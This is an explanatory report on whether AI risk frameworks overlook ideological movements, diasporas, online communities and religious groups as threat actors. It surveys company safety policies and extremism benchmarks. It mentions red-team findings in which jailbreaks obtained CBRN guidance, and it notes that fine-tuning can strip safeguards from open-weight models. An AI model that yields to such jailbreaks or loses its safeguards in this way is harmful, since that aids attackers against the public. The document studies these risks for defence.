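# Ideological movements, diasporas, online communities and religious groups in AI threat models

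## Groups that are neither states nor companies, and what a threat model is

A non-state transnational actor is a group or network that acts across national borders and is neither a government nor a commercial company. Examples include environmental campaigns, emigrant associations, open-source software projects, churches with congregations on several continents, and jihadist networks. Some of these groups now adapt or run artificial intelligence systems, mostly for peaceful ends. Companies and governments publish AI risk frameworks, which set out how AI could cause serious harm and what they will do about it. The people who write these frameworks tend to focus on states, companies, and a "malicious actor" they describe little further. People disagree about whether this gives too little weight to ideological movements, diaspora networks, online communities and religious groups, and the disagreement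 is partly about terminology.

### Where the idea comes from

For much of the twentieth century, scholars of international relations treated world politics as relations between states. Nye and Keohane (1971), in *Transnational Relations and World Politics*, objected that much politically important traffic crosses borders without any government controlling it. They define an interaction as transnational when something (information, money, goods or people) moves across a state boundary and at least one of the parties is not an agent of a government or of an intergovernmental body such as the United Nations. Their examples include multinational firms, revolutionary movements, foundations and global religious organisations. They noted that most such organisations keep close ties to one country; the Ford Foundation's international staff, for example, was predominantly American.

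Keck and Sikkink (1998), in *Activists beyond Borders*, described a narrower class, the transnational advocacy network. Shared principles and values hold such a network together, and it gives citizens a voice outside their own state. They also observed that these networks can bring resources into politics both at home and abroad. For AI, the resources probably matter more than the voice, because people who can send testimony and money across a border can also send model files and training data.

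The definition excludes companies because they are already central to AI policy, since they train the largest models and write many of the frameworks. Other classifications include them. In *Non-State Actors Playing Greater Roles in Governance and International Affairs*, the US National Intelligence Council (2023), which writes assessments for the American intelligence agencies, sorted non-state actors into seven overlapping types, including companies and provincial governments. It judged that technology is making these actors stronger, but that they are unlikely to eclipse states in the foreseeable future because their power tends to lie in narrow areas. Nearly all of them presumably cannot train the largest AI models, but they may well be able to modify a model that somebody else trained.

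### Four kinds of group

A cause holds an ideological movement together. Greenpeace is a movement with a formal organisation, funded by foundation grants and individual supporters. Anonymous, the hacker collective, has hardly any organisation, and the National Intelligence Council observed that people acting under its name sometimes launch cyberattacks for contradictory goals. Movements can raise money and, more importantly, attract volunteers who will do tedious work for nothing. A small minority turn to violent extremism, which means supporting or using violence to advance an ideological, religious or political cause.

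A diaspora consists of people who left a country or region, or whose forebears did, and who keep ties to it. Its associations, professional networks and community media act, though the diaspora as a whole almost never does. These groups can draw on money, skills that members acquired abroad, and trust between families who have known each other for decades. A diaspora may include both the speakers and the engineers needed to build a speech recogniser for a language that commercial developers ignore.

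Online communities form around an activity, such as writing software, making images or modifying AI models. Members may never learn each other's names, so they base trust on past work. They pool their skills through many small contributions and sometimes lend their graphics cards. The total can be very large. The National Intelligence Council cited a 2020 industry survey in which open-source components made up roughly 75 percent of the code that global software companies used across 17 sectors. Open-source programmers have also let in errors, some deliberate, that disrupted whole industries.

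A religious group shares a faith, and often buildings, schools, charities and a clergy. It can raise money and volunteers much as a movement can, but its endorsement usually carries more legitimacy. Believers will initially trust a chatbot that a bishop or a council of scholars endorses more than a start-up's product. That trust helps people who want sound advice in their own language, but it would equally help an impostor.

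These kinds of group overlap. A temple founded by emigrants that runs a busy chat server is a religious group, part of a diaspora and an online community. The categories reflect what ties people together, so they reveal little about how well a group can carry out a plan. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes describing an actor's capability without reference to identity or affiliation, using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Each attribute has graded tiers, with financial capacity ranging from under $1,000 to over $10 million and time horizon from under a day to more than six months.

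Online communities don't fit Zhang's organisational tiers well. The lowest tier is one to four people who do everything themselves. Higher tiers add a leader, then defined roles, then a central command, and the top tier is an institution of a hundred or more people with formal ways of keeping knowledge. An open-source project with thousands of contributors has an excellent public archive, which is a property of the top tier, but lacks the central command that the tier below requires. Zhang drew much of the scale from research on terrorist organisations, which may explain the mismatch.

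### Threat models and the terms around them

A threat model is a description of who might cause a harm, with what means, by what steps and to whom. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (2025), in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, advises developers to list these descriptions, which it calls threat profiles, before they train a model. It recommends that each profile identify the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how a model could help with each task, and the harm itself.

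Suppose the worry is propaganda from a violent movement. The actor is a handful of volunteers who write well in one language, and the harm is recruitment in countries whose languages nobody in the movement speaks. The tasks are writing, translating, getting the material past platform moderators, and winning the trust of particular readers. A language model helps a great deal with translation, but it may help much less with trust, which in the past has often depended on personal connections. The Institute points out that public harms usually need a whole chain of tasks to succeed, and that a model improves only some of them. Threat models often leave the chain vague. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults Meta for not setting out the individual steps of its threat scenarios precisely enough.

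A threat model can change entirely with the actor, even when the AI model's abilities stay the same. The Institute's example is software that finds security holes automatically. A criminal organisation and a nation state would use it differently, so a developer needs a profile for each. The argument about underweighting depends on questions such as whether a religious network or an online community would need a third.

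An actor can stand in several relations to an AI system. A developer trains or modifies a model, as when a university group trains one on medical texts. A deployer puts a model into use for others, as when a charity offers refugees a legal-advice chatbot. A misuser does harm with it, as when a fraudster clones a relative's voice to ask for money. One group can be all of these on different days. The U.S. AI Safety Institute splits the chain more finely and gives separate advice to platforms that host models, which is the closest description of an online community that runs a site for sharing them. (The "provider" of European law is a different term, with a legal meaning of its own.)

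An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. For example, users can run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on private machines, and OpenAI cannot recall the copies. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source in the full sense, because the developer may keep the training data and code private. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterward. They add that local groups can adapt open models to neglected languages, keep sensitive data on their own premises and work offline. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) links open-weight models to many misuse incidents and puts them about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models.

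Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to change what it does. For example, a diocese might fine-tune a model on its catechism so that the answers follow church teaching. The same method can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Zhang places direct work on a model's weights at the fourth of five levels of technical skill, but Tse and colleagues point out that once one person strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result, everyone who downloads it gets a model without them. They add that the largest open models take so much hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk from those models comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

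Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Zhang reports a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with ordinary internet search. The trial measured knowledge, not the ability to do laboratory work. Uplift matters for small groups chiefly because it can lower the capability floor, the least skill a person needs for a successful attack. The floor has dropped if, for example, a beginner with a model can now carry out an intrusion that used to require a trained programmer.

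Most large AI companies publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The usual triggers are capabilities related to cyberattack and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic, for instance, kept its Mythos model from general release because of its cyberattack abilities.

Legislators have often reached for a different trigger, the compute threshold: an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which legal duties apply. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its maker shows otherwise. Small groups sit a very long way below that. By the usual rule of thumb, training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. If the diocese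 fine-tunes a model of 30 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, it spends about

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

which is more than five million times less than the threshold. The fine-tuned model may still be nearly as capable as the one it came from, since most of the computation went into the original training.

### Hard cases

A militia that a foreign government arms and pays is still a non-state group if actors are classified by their position inside or outside a government. Nye and Keohane chose that test because an actor's role can shift back and forth, and nobody can say exactly where it changes. The National Intelligence Council likewise lists Iran's cooperation with Iraqi groups such as Kata'ib Hizballah as a case of states working with non-state actors. A force that a government has taken under its own command does not count, and neither does Vagner, which is a Russian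 mercenary company. But if the militia's sponsor supplies its AI tools, a threat model should assume the militia has close to the sponsor's resources, and a tally of harms should not treat the result as something non-state groups can do unaided. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in a security dialogue, Qi Haotian argues more broadly that models, data and skilled people move between the state and non-state worlds.

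A volunteer collective with a registered foundation is easier to classify. Bellingcat, the investigative group based in the Netherlands, had about 18 professional staff and a wider network of volunteers when the National Intelligence Council described it. The collective fits the definition because registration makes a group a legal person that can hold money and be sued, but not a commercial company. If its founders later start a firm to sell its tools, the volunteers still fit the definition, but the firm does not.

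The statistics depend most on how one classifies lone attackers immersed in an online community. One person is not a group or network, so the attacker does not count. The National Intelligence Council does have a category for "super-empowered individuals", but it is concerned with influence and wealth as much as violence. The community itself may count, and then someone has to decide how much of the attack to attribute to it. Zhang takes two useful scales from earlier work on lone offenders, which measure how much direct help the person had from others and how far others directed the decision. Someone who only read a forum's posts scores low on both. Someone whom forum members coached in using a modified model scores high on direct help, and the community took part in that attack. Attributing every such attack to a group would overstate the case for taking groups seriously, while attributing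 none to a group would hide where the attacker learned the method.

A church that runs a chatbot is non-state and non-commercial, but it may not be transnational. A better test than online reach, which would include nearly every website owner, is whether the group's members or work regularly cross borders. A worldwide denomination qualifies, but a single parish normally does not. A denomination that runs a chatbot is a deployer, and also a developer if it fine-tunes the model. Neither role makes it a misuser, though it could still cause harm by accident. Tse and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning on ordinary data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

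### Three meanings of "underweight"

Someone who says that AI risk frameworks underweight these groups may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the other two.

The claim may be that the documents seldom name these groups, which a reader can check by going through the texts. Kyle Chan's essay in the Brookings collection, for example, lists individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations as the non-state actors of concern. That list covers violent movements but leaves out diasporas, software communities and peaceful religious bodies. A document can still cover a group it doesn't name, since a test of what an AI model can do for a novice applies to novices of every affiliation.

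Or the claim may be that a group gets a smaller share of effort, meaning testing and money, than its share of expected harm. Expected harm is the probability of each harmful event multiplied by its severity, summed over all events. If a kind of group accounts for 10 percent of expected harm and gets 2 percent of the effort, it is underweight by a factor of five. Nobody has numbers precise enough for this calculation. A one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people contributes 100 expected deaths a year, as much as a string of small attacks that reliably kills 100. Two analysts whose estimates for the rare attack differ tenfold will therefore assign groups quite different shares of expected harm. Effort is also hard to divide among groups, because one biology test covers every actor at the skill level it represents.

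The remaining claim is that the group has no legal duties. This can be checked in the statutes, and the answer can differ between a foundation and the volunteers around it. Legislators may have left out a duty by oversight, or deliberately because they judged that volunteers do little harm and that paperwork would drive them away. Where a duty does exist, regulators may be unable to find the people it binds.

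## How current AI risk frameworks describe threat actors

The claim that AI risk frameworks seldom name these groups is the easiest of the three to check, because the frameworks are public. Zhang has already reviewed the largest set, the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by April 21, 2026, and copied out every phrase in which a company describes the people it is worried about. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers the same twelve companies in its running comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Zhang looked only at CBRN weapons and cyberattack, the two most prominent kinds of misuse in the literature on frontier AI.

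### What twelve companies call an attacker

Eight of the twelve frameworks describe an attacker for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, or both. The other four, from Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, either leave attackers out or discuss the harm without indicating who would cause it. Anthropic's framework describes attackers for chemical and biological weapons but not for cyberattack.

Most of the descriptions are about education and skill. Amazon's CBRN attacker is "a non-subject matter expert", and its cyber attacker understands offensive operations about as well as an undergraduate. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, describes someone with only introductory biology. Microsoft's skill levels range from low-skilled to PhD. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, gives the most detailed description, of a malicious person as able as a talented computer science undergraduate who has three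 months and a $1 million computing budget. An evaluator could build a test around that person much more easily than around Microsoft's "low-skilled actor".

Other companies classify attackers by their resources. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" for CBRN and "well-resourced state actors" for cyberattack. Meta considers both resources and skill, and describes how attackers organise themselves in slightly more detail than the others do. Its descriptions range from "small cells" of people with low or moderate skill to a well-resourced group of highly skilled people.

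Only OpenAI uses the word "terrorists". It also refers to "non-state actors", "unilateral actors" and "professional hackers". No company in Zhang's extracts mentions a diaspora, an online community or a religious body. The closest any comes to an ideological movement is OpenAI's mention of terrorists or perhaps Meta's mention of cells.

Zhang objects mostly to vagueness about what makes someone an expert and where low skill ends. The companies need clear definitions because several of them promise realistic tests. Meta wants to model competent, motivated adversaries and account for their money and laboratory access, and OpenAI aims for the high end of what threat actors could get out of a model. Testers must decide, for instance, how many tries the model gets at each problem. If one success in a hundred tries counts as a pass, the test represents an attacker with patience and a budget, while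 a limit of five tries represents someone with less of both. Zhang proposes the six graded attributes because "well-resourced" is too vague to settle such choices.

The survey also has little information on open-weight models. Most of the companies in it sell access to closed models, and Zhang could not fill the gap because MiniMax and DeepSeek, which are major open-weight developers, have largely published no descriptions of attackers. Small groups can modify open-weight models without the developer knowing, so public descriptions of attackers are scarcest for the models where they would be most useful.

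If a company has overlooked some kind of attacker, its framework probably won't help it notice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the risk-management group SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and they tend to work from a fixed list of harms. The median score for identifying risks of any kind was 16 percent, and a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would reach only 47 percent. The scores cover only what companies have published, and some may well do more.

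### The versions now in force

Companies revise these documents often, so some of Zhang's quotations are already out of date.

The OpenAI wording that Zhang quoted, from version 2 of its framework (April 2025), still stands. OpenAI was still applying that version on September 1, 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that work on a new version had begun.

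In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" biological and chemical capability if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI describes the resulting danger as more frequent terror events by non-state actors. An appendix lists terrorists as an example of malicious users who might ask a model to debug a biological weapon.

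The framework covers only very large harms, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People must also have been unable to cause the harm with earlier tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Recruitment by a violent movement would probably fail most of these tests. Version 2 also removed persuasion from the framework, and OpenAI now addresses it through rules on how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, does cover harmful manipulation and explains how the company's practices line up with Californian and European law.

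For novel chemical and biological weapons, Zhang quoted the phrase "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" from version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The threshold in version 3.4 (2026), in force since July 8, instead refers to "a well-resourced team". A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs of top universities. A model crosses the threshold if such a team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world able to design a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the revised threshold among the changes.

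The new phrase describes an attacker less like a volunteer group, which would rarely have millions of dollars. But Anthropic has kept its lower threshold, which covers known weapons and "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". For that threshold, it asks developers to show that individuals and fairly small teams would not become much more dangerous. None of the policy's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, which is consistent with the blank in Zhang's survey.

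Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) four days before Zhang's cut-off, and Zhang quoted the previous version. Version 3.1 still describes CBRN attackers as "low to medium resourced actors", but it adds a lower tier for them, which a model reaches when it creates a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm. Small groups matter more at this tier because they're more likely to manage a small attack than a catastrophic one. The framework also has a security level meant to stop insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors" from stealing a model.

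Google DeepMind has a third misuse category, harmful manipulation, which it describes as exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in severe harm. The company does not describe an attacker for this category. It could cover a movement looking for recruits or someone posing as a cleric, but also a government or an advertising firm.

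### Terrorism as a separate risk area

*Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) looks at the same three companies and finds that none treats terrorism and violent extremism as a risk area of its own, as they do CBRN weapons. OpenAI comes closest, because it names terrorists as possible users of chemical and biological weapons. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology, the academic arm of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), published the comparison in August 2026. GIFCT is a non-profit through which more than 30 technology platforms cooperate against terrorist use of their services.

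Companies address extremism in documents other than their safety frameworks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the testing report published with the model, lists extremism as a category of disallowed content. Anthropic included it as a scenario when testers played attackers against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Heath found nothing similar in Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in these cards, so a reader can't tell which movements the testers had in mind. All three companies also forbid terrorist use in their terms. A company may therefore check whether a model writes extremist material when asked, but a bad result would not by itself trigger the safeguards in its safety framework.

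Public bodies also tend to leave terrorism and extremism out of their AI risk frameworks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Heath notes that terrorist use is not among them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, names criminal misuse as one of its areas of work but doesn't name extremism. Heath found no mention of terrorism or of radicalisation by violent content in the widely used AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Heath identifies only one guide devoted to AI and violent extremism, published by the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism. It includes a template for assessing risks, but it is voluntary and intended for people who work on preventing extremism, not AI developers.

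Frameworks can cover terrorism without giving it its own heading, and Heath accepts that it falls under several existing categories, including CBRN weapons, cyberattack and manipulation. He also accepts that some scholars of terrorism think extremists' use of AI is still improvised and the risk overstated. His professional interest in the question is a reason for some caution about his recommendations. He runs a start-up that turns adversarial testing results into governance advice, tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic as a consultant, and recommends more such testing. His comparison of the three companies is easy to check, though, and it agrees with the current texts.

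### Tests of extremist use

Very few people have tested AI models specifically on requests that a violent extremist might make. Heath describes two academic studies that did. *Generating Terror*, published in 2024 by West Point, the US military academy, tested five AI platforms with a total of 2,250 direct and indirect requests related to terrorism and extremism. In 2025 Abishethvarman and colleagues released XGuard, a set of 3,840 prompts that draws on social media and news reports and covers recruitment, propaganda, tactical advice and instructions for attacks.

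Both teams found that safeguards failed at meaningful rates, across more than one type of request and more than one level of severity. But each study was done only once, so neither shows whether safeguards have improved since. AI models change so quickly that results from 2024 reveal little about the models on sale now.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with platforms on terrorist content, announced its Counter-Terrorism AI (CT-AI) Benchmark on July 2, 2026. Heath presents it as the first benchmark specifically about terrorism and violent extremism, though XGuard seems to have a fair claim to being first too. It matters more whether anyone will run the new benchmark on each major model as it comes out, which neither academic team set out to do.

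In February 2026 Alice, a firm that tests generative AI for safety, tried to get CBRN help from leading models in the way a lone attacker might. The testers repeatedly obtained operational guidance using jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) that required no technical skill.

*Generating Terror* and XGuard measure how often a model complies, which is different from uplift, since a model may write a recruitment post that any competent propagandist could have written in ten minutes. Both also sort requests by content, so a recruitment post counts the same whether a teenager or an organised movement asks for it. Their results are good evidence that safeguards can fail, but they don't show which groups benefit from these failures, or how much.

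### Scales and catalogues from outside the companies

The most precise scale in common use comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Nevo and colleagues at RAND drew it up in 2024 to work out how well a company must guard its model weights against theft. They divide attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity", which Zhang summarises as follows:

1. amateurs
2. skilled professionals who take an opportunity when they see one
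3. organised cybercriminals, and insiders at the company
4. the routine work of institutions with leading cyber abilities
5. the highest-priority work of the strongest of those institutions

For each tier, the RAND team considers how many attackers there are and their knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. An attacker in the second tier, for example, is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, a budget of up to $10,000 and their own equipment.

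Companies use these tiers in their own policies. Google DeepMind justifies a moderate level of security by arguing that the actors who would gain most from CBRN help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a theft threat at the level of RAND's third tier. Anthropic recommends that developers protect models capable of helping with novel weapons at roughly RAND's fourth security level, which is meant to stop attackers in the fourth tier.

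The tiers describe organisation in more detail than most of the company frameworks do, because they include headcount, but some groups are still hard to place. A hacker collective with three hundred skilled volunteers and no budget would match a high tier on headcount but a low one on budget. An employee who copies a model's weights out of political conviction falls in the third tier, as does one who sells them to a gang, although a company might need quite different measures to detect each of them. The tiers measure the ability to steal a model, so they don't apply to open-weight models.

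STIX, a standard format that cybersecurity analysts use to exchange threat reports, does record what kind of actor is involved. It has twelve types of threat actor, including criminal, hacker and terrorist, as well as seven roles, such as sponsor and malware author, and seven levels of sophistication. Zhang points out that analysts use these mainly as labels on shared reports, which makes them a poor guide to designing a test. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, came closer to test design in its 2024 work on biological misuse. It separated individuals from groups and rated each on their ability to do AI research, train large models, customise existing ones and carry out biological research.

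Saltman and Gilmour (2025) reviewed 13 AI frameworks, commitments and regulations from around the world in *Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief for GIFCT. They classed only two as regulatory, the EU's AI Act and China's interim measures on generative AI. The other eleven, classed as voluntary, include the NIST framework, the G7's code of conduct, the African Union's AI strategy and the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Six of the 13 set out a general approach to governance, four deal with the general safety of AI products, two regulate products and one concerns critical infrastructure.

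Saltman and Gilmour don't record which actors each of the 13 documents names, so their review can't be used to tell whether the documents overlook particular groups. But their recommendations suggest that they found little to build on. They ask technology companies to develop a shared account of how different violent non-state actors use AI, and they want research on how inconsistent definitions of such actors affect safety. They also note that some violent extremist groups aren't on any government's list of designated organisations, so a developer that uses those lists to decide who counts as a terrorist will miss these groups.

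Broad catalogues of AI risk are organised by harm and cause. MIT's AI Risk Repository collects more than 1,700 risks from the literature and codes each one by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the cause is deliberate, and whether it arises before or after a model's release. It would code an attack by a four-person cell and an attack by an army the same way, as deliberate human acts. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 independent experts, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, so its main headings don't distinguish between attackers either.

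### How the frameworks cover the four kinds of group

All eight companies that describe attackers grade them by skill, knowledge or money. When they mention organisation, they mostly mean size. Anthropic refers to individuals and small teams, and Meta refers to cells and groups. None distinguishes a hierarchy from a loose network, or paid staff from volunteers, and none considers how members come to trust each other. These features best distinguish an online community or a diaspora association from a criminal gang with the same budget.

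In the table, "named" means the text has a word for that kind of group or for its violent members. "Implicit" means it has no such word but describes an attacker or a type of misuse broadly enough to include someone from the group. "Absent" means it does neither. The entries concern only misuse, and none of the descriptions of attackers covers a diocese that deploys a chatbot or a volunteer project that fine-tunes a model for a neglected language. The entries for the nine companies other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely on Zhang's extracts, and those for the four public bodies rely on Heath's reading.

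| Framework | Ideological movements | Diaspora networks | Online communities | Religious groups | Wording that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Named (violent members only) | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | "terrorists", "non-state actors", "novice" actors |
| Anthropic | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | "individuals or groups", "a well-resourced team" |
| Google DeepMind | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | "low to medium resourced actors" |
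| Amazon, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | Levels of skill, money or team size |
| Cohere, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | Implicit at most | Implicit at most | Implicit at most | Implicit at most | No attacker described for CBRN or cyberattack |
| EU Code of Practice | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | Four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation |
| UK AI Security Institute | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | Criminal misuse |
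| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | A general process, with no mention of terrorism |
| UN Office of Counter-Terrorism guide | Named (violent members only) | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | Violent extremism |
| RAND's five tiers | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | Headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time |

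## The view that frameworks underweight these groups

Most frameworks define threat actors by skill level or budget, which can describe almost anyone, so they already cover violent members of all four kinds of group by implication. Critics who find this inadequate rely on four premises, all of which their argument needs: capable models reach the public quickly, some organised groups want to do harm or will take risks that others refuse, organising across borders gives groups something a lone user lacks, and current frameworks neither test for this nor plan for it.

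### How well the premises hold up

Capable models reach the public quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months, while the UK's AI institute puts it at four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A company that keeps a dangerous capability behind safeguards therefore probably delays its spread by months, unless the developers of open models also hold it back.

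Some organised groups plainly want to do harm, and *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (Fishman, 2026) makes the best case that they will also take risks governments refuse. Brian Fishman used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist organisations, and he co-founded Cinder, which sells safety tools to AI companies. He points out that a weapon that picks its own targets may hit the wrong thing, wastes money if it fails, and exposes its owner to political and moral fallout for killing the wrong people. Armies worry about all three drawbacks, but a group that attacks crowds and doesn't much mind whom it hits can make do with a cheap drone and a mediocre open model.

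However, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) notes that a group with close ties to a local population risks losing recruits, resources and legitimacy if it kills indiscriminately. Fishman also notes that many terrorist groups calibrate their violence carefully. So the premise seems much more plausible for a drone attack on a market than for a pandemic. The strong community ties of religious and diaspora groups may restrain a violent faction more often than they help it.

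The premise about organisation matters most, because without it the argument shows only that frameworks should cover individuals. AI may also be weakening that premise, since lone attackers need a group less as chatbots improve. Kempkey and colleagues explain why a chatbot is useful to someone plotting alone. Unlike a manual, it can answer follow-up questions and adapt its advice, and the plotter doesn't have to confide in a human mentor who may turn out to be an informer.

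Defenders of the premise therefore have to point to things a chatbot can't supply. Kempkey and colleagues mainly point to tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something under real conditions, such as flying a drone while an enemy tries to stop it. They cite a study by Thomas Hegghammer, a scholar of jihadism, who found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came back to take part in a plot at home, but that plots including such people were more likely to kill. Software also can't easily supply money, safe territory or someone in another country who will vouch for a stranger.

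Heath found that none of the three largest labs treats terrorism as a risk area of its own in testing and planning. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) makes the same criticism of governments, whose security reviews of unreleased models focus on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The organisation has an interest in this conclusion because it offers to help developers test for terrorism risks. Tests on novices also cover members of movements, but a test in which one novice questions one model will miss what a group gains by dividing the work between a translator, a programmer and someone with combat experience.

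People who accept all four premises can still mean different things by "underweight". Some think the labs neglect ordinary violence, others think analysts neglect wars outside great-power rivalry, and a few are more concerned about volunteers who build AI for peaceful reasons.

### Ordinary violence and the capability floor

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argued in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026) that the labs have neglected guns and conventional explosives because they focus on CBRN weapons. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and conventional explosives, and he thinks AI is most likely to contribute to terrorism by making such attacks more effective.

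He compares attacks in pairs. By his count the Boston Marathon bombing killed five people and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168, while the San Bernardino attack killed 14 and the Paris attacks killed 130. He attributes the difference within each pair largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

The pairs support him only partly. The Boston bombers worked from instructions in an al-Qaeda magazine. The Oklahoma City bombers also read manuals, but they had military training, and the Paris attackers belonged to ISIS. The pairs may therefore show the value of training and organisation as much as that of information. That would strengthen the case for paying attention to groups but weaken the case that a chatbot could enable attackers like those in Boston to carry out an attack like Oklahoma City.

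Brobst has a more convincing example, in which AI helps a group that is already organised. Militants linked to al-Qaeda ambush a Russian convoy in Africa and capture a heavy machine gun that none of them can operate. They use AI to translate a Russian manual and an English-language video into Bambara, and the gun makes their next raid more successful. A test for CBRN uplift would not detect this, and a request to translate a manual does not look much like misuse. Brobst wants labs to hire experts in conventional weapons, tighten safeguards on translating weapons manuals, and consider how likely a threat is as well as how large.

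The capability floor argument also supports this conclusion. Fishman, who wrote most of his article in late 2024 and published it in March 2026, borrowed the idea from programming, where AI has made strong teams stronger but has also let people who aren't engineers build software. "Raising the capability floor is as revolutionary as blowing away the ceiling", he writes, and he expects the same to be true of targeted violence carried out from a distance. In April, Veilleux-Lepage (2026) described the argument in *Beyond Misuse* as one about lowering the minimum competence that violence requires. Both descriptions refer to the same change, in which the least able people can do more and an attack therefore requires less ability.

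In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that murderous doctors are rare because the long training that teaches someone how to poison people also instils an ethical code. He worries that someone who gets the ability from a chatbot gets neither the training nor the code. This is plausible, but murderous doctors may also be rare because very few people of any profession want to murder anyone. The argument also applies more naturally to isolated individuals than to movements, which have their own norms, good or bad, and can enforce them.

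Fishman also explains why ordinary violence gets less attention. National security analysts tend to think first about competition between states, particularly with China. AI companies have good reasons to emphasise the same concerns, but they also see the government as a customer and a regulator, and they benefit politically when officials regard AI as central to national security. Fishman acknowledges his own commercial interest in the subject, and he ranks novel biological weapons, would-be autocrats and AI systems acting on their own as greater dangers than terrorism.

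There is not much evidence yet that AI has made attacks deadlier. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, which West Point's Combating Terrorism Center published in May 2026, accepts that language models make some terrorist activities more efficient and accessible, but finds limited evidence that they significantly improve operational capability. Kempkey and colleagues reach a similar judgement about the 2025 attacks and plots in which people used AI for planning. Both judgements are about the past, but Fishman predicts attacks with AI-enabled weapons within the next few years.

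### Conflicts outside great-power rivalry

In an August 2026 paper, Kempkey and colleagues argue that research on AI and war has focused almost entirely on great powers and neglected civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts involving smaller states or non-state groups. They ask whether these conflicts matter far less than great-power conflict as a source of catastrophic risk, as is commonly assumed, or come within a factor of ten of it. They consider three dangers: that small wars draw in great powers, that they worsen catastrophic terrorism, and that they lead to loss of control over AI systems. Only terrorism bears closely on the groups discussed here.

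Their model of terrorism is a product of three factors:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity.

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try to carry out a catastrophic attack, the success rate is the chance that an attempt works, and severity is the harm a successful attack does. The next question is whether each of three pathways would raise each factor.

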